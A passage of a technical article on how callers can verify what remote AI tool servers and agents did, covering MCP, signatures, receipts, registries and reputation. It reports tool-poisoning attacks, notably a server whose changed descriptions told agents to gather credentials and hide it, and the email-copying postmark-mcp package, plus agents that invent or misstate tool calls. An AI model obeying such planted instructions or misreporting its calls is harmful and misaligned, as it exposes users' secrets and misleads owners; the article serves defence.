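# Verifying what a remote agent or tool server actually did

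## What a caller can and cannot see of a remote tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Most of these actions go through tools, which are functions that another program offers to the agent. That program often belongs to a different company and runs on that company's machines. The agent sends a request over the internet and gets a reply. Verification here means finding out what the remote party did between the request and the reply, without simply trusting the reply.

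Customers of online services have faced this gap for decades, and they mostly rely on contracts, brand names and complaints to deal with it. When the customer is an agent, there may be no person watching who could complain. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, describes agents that already run transactions and chains of sub-agents across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. Such an agent may take several further steps based on a false reply before anyone looks at it.

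Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requests and replies that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools to agents is called a tool server. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### One email, step by step

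Suppose the head of a small firm asks an agent to email an invoice to Alice. We call this person, on whose behalf the agent acts, the owner. The caller is the agent and the software that runs it. In MCP, the networking part of that software is called the client.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the July 2026 specification that governs tool calls, the client first asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema (a formal template for the inputs). To send an email, for example, the model picks an email tool from the list and fills in the address, subject and text. The client then sends a request with an ID number, the tool's name and those inputs. The specification recommends that the client show the user the inputs before sending them and that a person always be able to refuse the call. Up to this point, the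 owner can see everything, provided the software displays it.

After that, the work moves to other companies' machines. The server's code builds a message and passes it to an email provider, often a third company. The provider queues the message and tries to deliver it to the recipient's mail system, which may accept it, reject it or file it as spam. The server can reply to the caller without waiting for any of this. Its reply is a result with the same ID number as the request, a type field reading "complete", an error flag set to false, and a line of text such as "sent".

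| Step | Who can observe it | What the caller has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Owner asks for the invoice to go out | Owner, caller | The instruction |
| Model chooses the tool and fills in the inputs | Caller; the owner too, if the client shows them | The inputs |
| Client sends the request | Caller, tool server's operator | A copy of the request |
| Server's code runs | Tool server's operator | Nothing |
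| Server passes the message to an email provider | Tool server's operator, email provider | Nothing |
| Provider delivers the message or fails to | Email provider, recipient's mail system | Nothing |
| Server replies | Tool server's operator, caller | The word "sent" |
| Agent reports back | Caller, owner | Its own report |

In Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a type field of "complete" indicates that the request completed successfully. The operator's own code writes that value, so a server that delivered an email, one that lost it and one that never tried to send it can all return exactly the same bytes.

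ArkForge's *Proving an MCP Tool Call Happened* (2026), a walkthrough from a vendor in this field, opens with a dispute over an emailed invoice. The tool returns the status "sent", but three weeks later Alice says invoice 4021 never came. The email provider's interface might have failed without raising an error. Neither side has an independent record of what left the server or how the provider responded.

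### What MCP offers as evidence

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol is the largest since the protocol's launch. It changed a good deal about how calls travel but added nothing that proves execution. The list of changes since the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains no signed results, no receipts (signed records of single calls) and no attestation (a signed statement from hardware about which software it loaded). In *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)*, the developer vaaraio (2026) published trial code in May for a proposal to attest tool calls, but the proposal is not among the July changes.

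A caller could mistake several features of MCP for evidence of what a server did. A server should put its name and version in every result, but its own software supplies both and the protocol does not verify them. Under the specification, developers should not base security decisions on them. Tools may also carry annotations about their behaviour, such as a hint that a tool only reads data, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. A server can also publish a template for its outputs, which the client can use to check the form of each reply, but a reply with an incorrect total can still pass that check.

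MCP connections normally run over TLS, the same encryption layer that secures web pages. TLS shows the caller that the machine at the other end holds a valid certificate for its domain name, and it stops outsiders from altering messages on the way. But it covers only one connection at a time. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a call often passes through an orchestrator, a gateway and a further service, and that the original caller's identity is lost at the first machine that ends the encrypted connection. The caller sees only that first machine. Security guidance published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, adds that MCP does not itself handle message integrity and leaves it to the transport layer.

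The protocol's authorisation rules mostly let the server check that the client has permission to call, and do little to help the client check the server. MCP launched without any authorisation rules. Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that its maintainers have tightened the rules in every revision since, and that older servers may not have kept up. The specification still recommends rather than requires them for servers reached over the web.

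Tracing is the closest a caller gets to seeing inside a remote tool call. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes how a shared trace identifier can follow one call through the client, the server and whatever the server calls downstream, so that all the entries appear as a single tree. However, each party writes its own entries, and an operator can edit a trace as easily as any other log. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) argues that a record is exactly as trustworthy as whoever kept it, and distinguishes permission to make a call, an operator's view of its own system, and evidence that a sceptical outsider can check. Siddique is promoting a project that produces this third kind of evidence, but the distinction does not depend on the project.

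A July change makes the caller's position slightly worse. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client can no longer resume it and must send the call again as a new request with a new ID. If the server had already sent the invoice, Alice may get two. To prevent this, the server must recognise the repeated call. The NSA observed in its May guidance that MCP does not enforce this and that implementers may overlook it entirely.

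### When the remote party is another agent

Some requests go to an agent instead of a tool, usually in the Agent2Agent (A2A) format, which Google published in April 2025. One stated goal of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools, so the caller's limited view is intentional.

*A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers, describes what the caller receives: an agent card, an ID for each task, a series of task states such as "working" and "completed", and any output. The agent card is a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills and how to reach it. The remote agent reports all the states itself. Operators can sign their cards, which ties each card to a publisher and exposes later tampering, but the content is still the operator's own description. Otsuka and colleagues point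 out that no third party vouches for the model behind an agent or for how the agent behaves.

The remote agent may also call tool servers run by other companies. It may then report "completed" because one of those servers returned "sent", even though the remote agent, like the caller, had no way to check that anything was sent.

### Five claims, and how each can be false

A caller may want to verify any of five things about a remote tool call: who answered, which code ran, whether the computation was right, whether the effect happened, and whether the server did anything else. A reply of "sent" does not prove any of them.

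An impostor can answer a call meant for the real tool. MCP requires no global registry of names. Tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers can have the same name, so an attacker can offer a second email tool under the same name as the real one. The NSA reports that some client software resolved tool names automatically from public registries or local modules, which let attackers substitute their own code. An impostor that receives the invoice can read it, discard it and return a normal reply.

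Even when the right company answers, its server may run different code from what the owner's staff reviewed. The operator may have shipped an update, or an intruder may have changed the program. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp. The server advertised a harmless instruction at installation, so a review at that point would have found nothing wrong, and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

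The third claim is that the result is correct. Suppose the tool also converts the invoice from dollars to euros but uses last month's exchange rate. The email arrives and the reply is well formed, but the amount is wrong. Computation is a small part of an email tool's job, but it is the entire service a hosted language model provides, and the caller usually has no correct answer to compare the output with.

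Alice's missing invoice is a failure of the fourth claim, the effect. A test of paid tool calls gives a cleaner example, because the testers knew what had actually happened. In Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, two engineers built a server that charges for each call. The caller's payment authorisation carried a genuine signature, and the server returned a success flag, the amount and a transaction number. But no money had moved, because the engineers had deliberately left out the final settlement step. They marked the fake transaction number as simulated, which a dishonest operator would not have done.

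Last, the server may do everything the owner asked and something more. For example, it might send the invoice to Alice and a blind copy to a stranger, as a release of the postmark-mcp package did in 2025. The other claims can all still be true: the server belongs to the right company and runs the code it published, the total is right, and the email was delivered. The claim that the server did nothing else is the hardest to support, because only a complete record of everything the server sent could show that there was no second email.

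### Where false replies come from

The same false "sent" can have four different sources, and a check that catches one may miss another.

Honest error is the mildest cause of a false reply. A provider may fail silently, or a programmer may treat "queued" as "delivered". The operator has nothing to hide, so its logs are useful and it will probably help to trace the fault. The caller can detect the error by asking Alice whether the message arrived, but not by requiring signed replies, because a mistaken server will sign a false reply.

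An operator may deliberately cut costs by returning stale data, skipping a step, or serving a cheaper model than the one it advertised (model substitution). Such an operator weighs the savings against the risk of getting caught. If cheating saves *s* on each call, the caller checks a fraction *p* of calls, and getting caught costs the operator *L*, then cheating stops paying roughly when *p* × *L* exceeds *s*. With a saving of one cent and a loss of 100 dollars, checking a little more than one call in 10,000 is enough. This assumes that a check always detects cheating and that the operator cannot tell which calls the caller will check.

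Neither assumption holds for a malicious server. Its operator wants the data or the money, and one success may be worth more than any later penalty. The server can behave perfectly in tests and attack a single chosen customer, so good average results over many calls offer little protection. The caller therefore needs evidence about each call that matters, or must limit what the server receives.

The caller's side can also misreport a call. An agent may report that it sent an invoice when it never made the call, or a company may deny a request that its agent did make. The agent's owner can catch the first fairly easily by comparing the agent's account with the client's log, which the model does not normally write. A customer or an auditor cannot rely on this comparison, because the owner's side controls both records. Operators' logs have the same weakness. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an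 individual IETF draft and not a standard, starts from the problem that a malicious operator can silently alter or omit entries. If each side might lie about the other, at least one piece of evidence has to come from someone who could not have forged it alone.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and nonces

Four devices from cryptography recur in nearly every method for producing such evidence.

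A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a common choice, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" one that begins 185f8db3. No one has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so someone who kept only the hash of an invoice can later tell whether a file is that invoice. The NSA recommends that organisations log hashes of tool results where feasible. Hashes do not reliably keep secrets, though. If a stranger has the hash and knows the whole invoice except an amount below 10,000 euros, there are only a million possible amounts to the cent, and an ordinary laptop can hash all the versions in seconds.

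A digital signature shows who signed a piece of data. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Signing combines the secret key with the message to produce a value that anyone can check against the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A saved copy of a reply sent over TLS proves little to an outsider, because both ends of a TLS session hold the same message keys and either could fabricate a transcript afterwards. A signed reply convinces anyone who trusts that the public key belongs to the server's operator, but it proves only that someone with the secret key signed those exact bytes. The content may still be false, and a thief who copies the key can sign just as well.

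A commitment lets a party fix an answer now and reveal it later. The party takes its message *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

To open the commitment, the party reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The random number prevents the guessing attack on the invoice amount. Because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash, the party can't swap in a different message later. This matters when a caller can check only part of a long computation. The operator commits to every intermediate result before the caller chooses at random which ones to inspect. If the caller chose first, a cheating operator could do only the inspected steps properly.

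A valid signature does not show when a reply was signed. A signed "sent" from March still passes the signature test in June, so a server could save old replies and return them without doing any work. To prevent this, the caller includes a nonce, a random number used only once, and requires the server to sign it together with the answer. The server did not have the nonce before the request, so the signature must be newer than the request. The signature should also cover a hash of the request, because otherwise a new answer to one request could pass as the answer to another.

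The signer can also choose the nonce, in this case to stop a signed message from being used twice. In the Agentic AI Foundation test, the payer's software put a nonce and an expiry time into each payment authorisation. The payment processor keeps a list of used nonces and refuses any authorisation that repeats one. Agents can protect their credentials in a similar way. Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft alternative in which each use needs a new signature over the type of request, its address, the time and a nonce, so a stolen token is useless without the secret key.

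## Judging a tool server before using it

Before an agent first calls a tool server, the agent's owner or the owner's staff can find out who publishes the server, read its code if the code is public, ask for certificates and look at its record. One review can cover thousands of later calls, so it takes little effort per call. But a review describes the server only as it was that day, and the operator can change the server soon afterward.

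### Who publishes the server

Suppose the small firm from the invoice example needs an email tool and finds several with similar names. Many such tools appear in the MCP Registry, the official catalogue of public MCP servers. Each entry gives a server's name, a description and, instead of code, either a pointer to a package on a site such as npm (the main public library of JavaScript packages) or the web address of a remote server.

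According to Model Context Protocol, publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain before they can list servers under its name. An entry that starts with com.example therefore comes from someone who controls example.com. For npm packages, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* also requires the package's information file to contain the same server name as the registry entry. Only the package's publisher can edit that file, so a stranger can't claim someone else's package.

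These tests are good evidence of who made the listing, although they have had faults. GitHub's advisory *MCP Registry* (2026) disclosed in May 2026 that the registry skipped the ownership test for container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) whenever the site hosting the image was refusing requests because of heavy traffic. Any registered publisher could then list another company's image as their own. The advisory rates the flaw low severity, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-45781* lists versions before 1.7.9 as affected.

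The registry leaves checking what the code does to the package sites and to the marketplaces that copy its data. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they keep servers with known security vulnerabilities, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". At the registry's launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that members of the public can flag malicious servers, which maintainers can then take down. Somebody therefore has to discover the problem first, probably after using the server.

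The registry also freezes the entry for each published version, according to the Model Context Protocol FAQ. This helps with packages, where a version number usually points to a fixed set of files, but it does little for a remote server, whose operator can replace the program it runs without changing the entry.

Companies that make agents have their own server directories. Developers who list a server in Anthropic's directory agree to follow its security standards and investigate vulnerability reports, and Anthropic may remove any server at any time. The agent's owner therefore has the developer's promise, and the developer risks removal for breaking it.

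### What stands behind a listing

A registry listing is weak evidence that a server even works. The MCP Registry held 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tested a random sample of 400 from one part of the registry, the 7,258 active servers that users install from npm and run on their own computers. Afsar started each server once, without credentials and without repairing anything. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 150 failed to, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

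With 400 servers, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been temporary. Afsar also ran the same test on 24 well-known servers, and 16 started. That rate is higher, as expected, but 24 servers are too few to say by how much.

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. All the tools had well-formed input templates, but 58.8% had none of the optional annotations describing their behaviour. These annotations are unverified claims by the operator, but without them a reviewer can judge a tool only by its plain-language description.

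Half of the registry (12,004 servers) was remote-only in August, up from 43% in mid-July. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested such servers from the outside. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, internet scanners and public logs of web certificates, and confirmed 640 live MCP servers in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026. The full set of tests, which included mild versions of real attacks, was run on 414 of them. Padilla checked the results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities. In one case an outsider could insert commands into a server's database query, and in another a server would fetch addresses inside its cloud provider's network on request.

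Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth, the login standard that MCP recommends for servers on the web. Some of these used fixed tokens or API keys instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. Padilla also left out servers that rejected every probe, many of which probably had working logins. In the third run, which measured open access more directly, 106 of 464 servers exposed tools without requiring a credential.

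An open server also puts its honest customers at risk. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no credential and were advertised as able to run operating-system commands. A stranger who can run commands on a server may be able to change its code or read what other callers send it.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some may have come back at a new address, where a caller could not link them to their history. Padilla worked alone and used rules of thumb to count each type of flaw, so the 68 hand-checked cases are the most reliable part of the study.

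### Whether the code matches the description

When the source code is available, a reviewer can check whether a tool's description is true. This matters because the model chooses tools by their descriptions and never sees the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this check to 2,214 servers written in Python.

DCIChecker collects each tool's description and the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It adds the helper functions that this function uses, up to three levels down, and lists any sensitive operations, such as web requests. It then asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. Models tend to lean towards whatever a question suggests, so the two answers often disagree, as they did 38% of the time in a test on 400 real tools. A third prompt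 then asks a language model to compare the two arguments and decide.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 with a description to check. These tools belonged to 775 servers, 35% of the total. The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Some descriptions were simply wrong. For example, one tool was described as giving weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

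In 24.8% of the cases, or roughly 470 tools, the main fault was a side effect that the description left out. These tools changed stored data or settings, used far more computing resources than expected, or sent information to an outside address. These cases bear on the fifth claim, that the server did nothing else. Most of them need not be malicious. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves each query and reports it to an analytics service, which its developer may consider harmless.

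To measure the error rate, two of the researchers independently read 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the cleared ones had a mismatch. The program cleared about 15,100 tools in all. If 2.5% of those also had a mismatch, it missed around 380, and the true total would be closer to 2,200 than to 1,907. This estimate could be well off in either direction because it extrapolates from only five cases.

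Ordinary security scanners found far fewer mismatches than DCIChecker. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches in the 400 tools, DCIChecker found 192, Agent Scan (a scanner made for MCP) found 50, and Semgrep (a general code scanner) found five. The comparison favours DCIChecker because the sample came from its own results and the other scanners are built to detect attacks, not inaccurate descriptions. Scanners also raise false alarms. Afsar cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of a sample of MCP scanner alerts. Both clean scans and alerts are therefore weak evidence of whether a server is safe.

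None of this works on a remote server whose operator keeps the code private. Even if the operator publishes the code, the caller needs further evidence, such as hardware attestation, that the server is running that code.

### postmark-mcp: a package that turned

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had put an MCP server on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, a developer called phanpak uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark later stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm. The copy still looked official. Anyone can enter any name in a package's author field, and the copy's information file, reproduced in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), listed a man who, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, worked at Postmark and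 had made the original.

The postmark-mcp package worked as intended for fifteen versions. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public malware database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The caller could see no change, because the email still went out through Postmark's real service and the tool still reported success with a genuine message number.

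Judging by its release dates, the package was clean for only about two days, during which the developer released a new version every few hours. Snyk's timeline has the first version on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, and The Hacker News also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, nevertheless described a tool that people had come to trust as part of their daily work, and warned that such packages can be legitimate for months before they turn malicious.

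Nobody has a firm count of the victims either. Koi estimated about 300 organisations by guessing that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It then guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails daily. But one organisation can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Infosecurity Magazine also gives the figure of 300 organisations but describes it as a fifth of 15,000 users. A fifth of 15,000 is 3,000, so 15,000 is probably a mistake for 1,500.

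Several checks could have prevented the theft. The package was not among the tools that Postmark lists for its customers. The added line was in plain text on the users' computers, where anyone comparing two versions would have seen a stranger's email address. An owner could also have set the software to stay on version 1.0.15 until somebody had reviewed the next one. Only the version numbers from npm are reliable, because the information file inside version 1.0.18 gave the version as 1.0.14, and the program reported its version to callers as 1.0.0.

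The operator of a remote email server could add the same line on its own machine, and customers would have no file to compare and no old version to stay on. They might still find the hidden copies in the email provider's logs, where both Koi and Snyk told users to look.

### Deadbugz and the pinning of tool definitions

The postmark-mcp developer changed the code but not the tool's description. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the firm Pillar Security, describes a different server that changed its tool descriptions in August 2026 without changing its code. The server, named productivity-suite, offered one tool to format text and another to summarise it. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, sent new descriptions the next time the client asked for the list of tools. These contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history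 on the user's computer, and to hide this from the user. The agent itself would have done the searching, with whatever permissions the user had given it.

Fogel confirmed the behaviour by sending a few harmless texts to the live server and comparing the results with its public source code. A single GitHub account had tried to spread the server through 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects), all within 74 minutes on 10 August. Most would have added the server to a project's settings. None had been merged when Fogel reviewed them.

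The three-call delay helps such a server pass a short inspection. Padilla's scan, for example, tested for this kind of switch by fetching the list of tools, waiting 30 seconds or calling one tool, and fetching the list again. Deadbugz would still have shown its harmless descriptions the second time. Testers could make more calls, but an attacker could then raise the threshold.

Pinning avoids this race. When the owner approves a server, the client stores a hash of each tool's definition (its name, description and input schema). The client computes the hashes again every time the server sends its list of tools. If one has changed, however many calls came before, the client blocks that tool until a person approves the new definition. Fogel recommends pinning. Deadbugz also sent its instructions through prompts, ready-made messages that a server offers to clients, so a client that pins only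 the tools would not detect those instructions.

Few clients seem to pin anything. In September 2026, *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners to see what happens when an approved tool starts to accept more kinds of input. It determined the answer for six, none of which asked the user to approve the tool again. Visual Studio Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still holds if the rest of the definition changes. One developer kit could detect changes if the developer switched the feature on. A scanner called mcp-scan used to pin descriptions, but its makers have since removed that feature.

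One reason may be the number of questions that pinning creates. Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and worked out how often each rule would have interrupted the user. With the full definition pinned, users would have been asked 2,004 times, or about 50 times per server, about tools they had already approved. In 807 of those cases, only the description or title had changed. People who see that many questions tend to approve them without reading.

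### What SchemaCaps adds

SchemaCaps is a rule for asking less often. It compares the old and new input schemas and requires asking only if the new one lets the agent do something the old one did not. The motivating example comes from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its main tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 added an input called "shell", which selects the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so the update passed the usual compatibility test. But any rule the owner had about which commands were safe assumed a particular interpreter, and the agent could now pick another.

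Write [*S*] for the set of all inputs that a schema *S* accepts. A new schema *S*′ is backward compatible if every old input remains valid:

[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′]

SchemaCaps looks in the other direction. For each input field *a* that could carry authority, such as a destination address, it requires that the new schema allow no value that the old one ruled out:

π*ₐ*[*S*′] ⊆ π*ₐ*[*S*]

Here π*ₐ* picks out the values that field *a* can take. If this holds for every such field, the approval carries over without asking the user. If it fails, or if the program cannot tell, the program suspends the tool until the user decides. By default every field counts as one that could carry authority, so a server can't avoid the check by giving a dangerous field an innocent name. Leaving a field empty also counts as a value, because the server then fills it in. Making an email's recipient optional would therefore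 trigger a question to the user.

On the same 604 releases, SchemaCaps would have produced 645 prompts and a simple compatibility test 617, but the simple test would have let through 412 changes that widened what some field could hold. Most of those were probably harmless, but the researchers labelled them by hand and found at least 76 that added or widened a field with real authority. These came from a handful of servers, and the 39 servers are not a random sample, so the figures compare the two rules on these releases but do not show how common such changes are.

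The table applies each rule to the three cases above.

| Rule | Repeat questions | Desktop Commander's new input | Deadbugz's new descriptions | postmark-mcp's hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the full definition | 2,004 | Asks | Asks | Misses |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | Asks | Misses | Misses |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | Asks | Misses | Misses |
| Ask only if old calls break | 617 | Misses | Misses | Misses |

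SchemaCaps avoids so many questions partly because it ignores descriptions, which Deadbugz used for its attack. A client could combine SchemaCaps with a pin on the descriptions, but this would bring back at least the 807 questions about changed descriptions and titles, raising the total to 1,450 or more and undoing most of the reduction. A client might instead show the user only new descriptions that contain instructions to the agent, but a model would have to judge which ones do, and attackers can tailor their descriptions to that model.

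No rule in the table catches postmark-mcp, because its new version had the same definition as the old one. Ameur and colleagues staged this kind of change, and it got past every rule they tried. Users who install a package can guard against this by pinning its files as well, using a fixed version and hash, but callers of a remote server cannot.

### Certificates and audits

Businesses often ask a supplier for an audit report instead of inspecting it themselves. Software companies most often show a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples of evidence that the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

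SOC 2 is useful against careless operators. An auditor will want to see, for example, that staff review changes to the code and that former employees lose their access. But only the security criteria are compulsory, so a clean report may not cover the criteria closest to the caller's third claim, which concern whether processing is complete and accurate. The owner should check which criteria and which systems the report covers. The report also covers only a past period. A company that passed in June can change its email tool in July, and the next report may be a year away.

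AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, adds technical tests, such as attempts to make an agent leak data or follow a stranger's instructions. Certificates last a year, and the tests recur at least every quarter. That is more frequent than SOC 2, but a server like Deadbugz, which behaves well until a condition is met, could pass even daily tests.

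Signed catalogues certify the software, not the company behind it. Docker, which makes tools for packaging programs, builds many of the container images in its MCP catalogue itself and signs them. But if the source code already contained a hidden instruction to blind-copy emails, Docker's signature would cover that too. Ameur and colleagues mention a related proposal, ETDI, in which developers sign each version of their tool definitions. The client asks for approval again whenever the version changes, but a dishonest developer can still sign a dishonest update.

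Automated ratings are much quicker than audits. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for agents, publishes grades for about 32,000 MCP servers and checks npm for new versions every ten minutes. It computes each grade from the tools a server declares and whether the server requires a login. The grade indicates how much harm a server could do, which is useful to know before giving an agent access to it. But a fake email server and a real one declare the same tools, so they would tend to get similar grades.

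### Reputation scores

The remaining evidence is the server's record. A common way to turn a record into a number is the beta formula, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) set out in *The Beta Reputation System*:

score = (successes + 1) / (calls + 2)

The formula assumes that a server behaves well with a fixed but unknown probability *q*, and that before any evidence, all values of *q* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* calls, the likelihood of each *q* is proportional to *q*ˢ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of *q* weighted by these likelihoods is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A server with no record scores 1/2. One success raises the score to 2/3, and a long record without failures brings it close to 1 without reaching it.

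Counting releases instead of calls, postmark-mcp had fifteen successes out of fifteen, which gave it a score of 16/17, or 94%. The next release was malicious, but users would have counted it as a success until somebody noticed, because their emails arrived. That would have raised the score to 17/18. Once Koi exposed the theft, the score would have fallen only to 16/18, or 89%. It would have taken sixteen malicious releases to bring the score below one half.

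Jøsang and Ismail allow for this by giving older results less weight. Suppose each result counts half as much as the one after it. Fifteen clean releases then add up to about two successes, for a score of 3/4, and one bad release lowers it to 1/2. The score now reacts faster, but it still gives no warning before the first theft because it assumes that *q* is fixed. That assumption suits a server that fails at random, such as one with an unreliable connection, but not one whose dishonest operator chooses when to fail. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes several strategies of this type, such as building a good name on cheap items and then cheating on expensive ones, and shows in simulations that they beat the reputation systems of the time.

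Fake reviewers are a separate problem. If an operator creates 100 accounts and each reports one success, the score is 101/102, or 99%. Ten honest complaints would lower it only to 101/112, or 90%. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot in practice stop one party from appearing as many. Counting only reviewers with verified identities helps if those identities are expensive, but a GitHub account is free and a web domain costs a few dollars a year.

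Operators can also discard a bad name. A server that has dropped below 1/2 would do better to start again as a newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) found that when names are free, a community has to distrust all newcomers until they prove themselves, which is unfair to the honest ones. This would be a heavy burden for MCP servers. Afsar's two counts of the registry show a net gain of 7,587 servers in 39 days, so nearly a third of the servers listed in August 2026 had been there for less than six weeks.

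ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, makes this kind of record public. It defines three registries, for agents, feedback about them and checks on their work. Any account except those of the agent's operator can post feedback, which consists of a number, optional labels and a link to a file with more detail. Since the feedback is on a blockchain, the operator cannot quietly delete a complaint. ERC-8004 acknowledges that fake reviewers remain possible. Its function for summarising feedback therefore requires the caller to name the reviewers to be counted, so the score is useful only to a caller who already knows which reviewers to trust.

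The linked file can include proof that the reviewer paid for the service, and a signed receipt for the call could serve the same purpose. Such proof makes it harder to review a service without having used it. It does much less to stop operators from reviewing their own servers, because they can pay themselves through a second account and lose only the transaction fee.

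## Receipts made on the caller's side

Reviewing a server before use cannot show what happened in a particular call. To find that out, the owner needs a record of the call, which is easiest to make on the caller's side. Either the runtime (the software that carries out the calls a model requests) or a proxy (a separate program that passes messages between the agent and the tool server) can write the record. Neither needs help from the server's operator, so both work with existing servers. These records are most useful for catching an agent that misreports its own calls, which no check on the server would reveal.

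### One receipt, field by field

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NABAOS, a system that catches errors such as an agent reporting five emails from Alice when the email tool found three. The model requests a tool call from the runtime. The runtime makes the call, writes a receipt, and adds an authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute.

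| Field | Example | What a checker learns from it | Does the code cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | A unique identifier | Whether the call the agent cites took place | Yes |
| Tool name | email_search | Which tool the runtime called | Yes |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the search request | Whether a saved request is the one sent | Yes |
| Output hash | SHA-256 of the raw reply | Whether a saved reply is the one received | Yes |
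| Result count | 3 | Whether the agent's number is right | No |
| Facts | Sender Alice, subject "Deadline update" | Whether the agent's names, dates and prices are right | No |
| Time | 18 February 2024, 23:46:40 UTC | When the call took place | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | How long the call took | No |

The runtime puts the request into a canonical form, with a fixed field order and spacing, before hashing it. Otherwise the same request with its fields in a different order would give a different hash.

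The runtime then gives the model the three emails and the receipt's ID, but not the key, along with an instruction to label each factual claim in its answer with the claim's type and the receipt that supports it. The model writes "Alice sent you five emails", labels this as direct tool output and cites the receipt. A checking program looks up the ID. A missing receipt would mean that the model had invented the call. Here the receipt exists, so the program recomputes the authentication code to make sure nobody has altered the covered fields. It then compares the model's count of five with the recorded count of three and marks the claim as false before the owner sees it.

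Including the count in the receipt makes this check quick, because nobody has to find the saved reply and count the emails in it. Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the code, but the published formula for the code leaves out the count, the facts and the duration. Anyone who can edit the stored receipts could therefore change the three to a five, and the code would still match. If the runtime has kept the raw reply, a checker can confirm it against the output hash and count the emails again.

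The program checks other kinds of claims differently. If the agent says it found no emails, the program looks for a count of zero. If the agent cites a news site, the program looks for a receipt showing that the runtime fetched that site. If the agent says "Alice seems worried about the deadline", that is an inference, so the program can only confirm that there were emails from Alice and tell the owner that the worry is the agent's interpretation.

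### How many false claims NABAOS catches

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted an error into an otherwise correct answer, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types. The table compares NABAOS with a simpler method, which asks the model the same question twice and flags any claim that differs between the two answers.

| Inserted error | Caught by NABAOS | Caught by asking twice |
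|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 38% |
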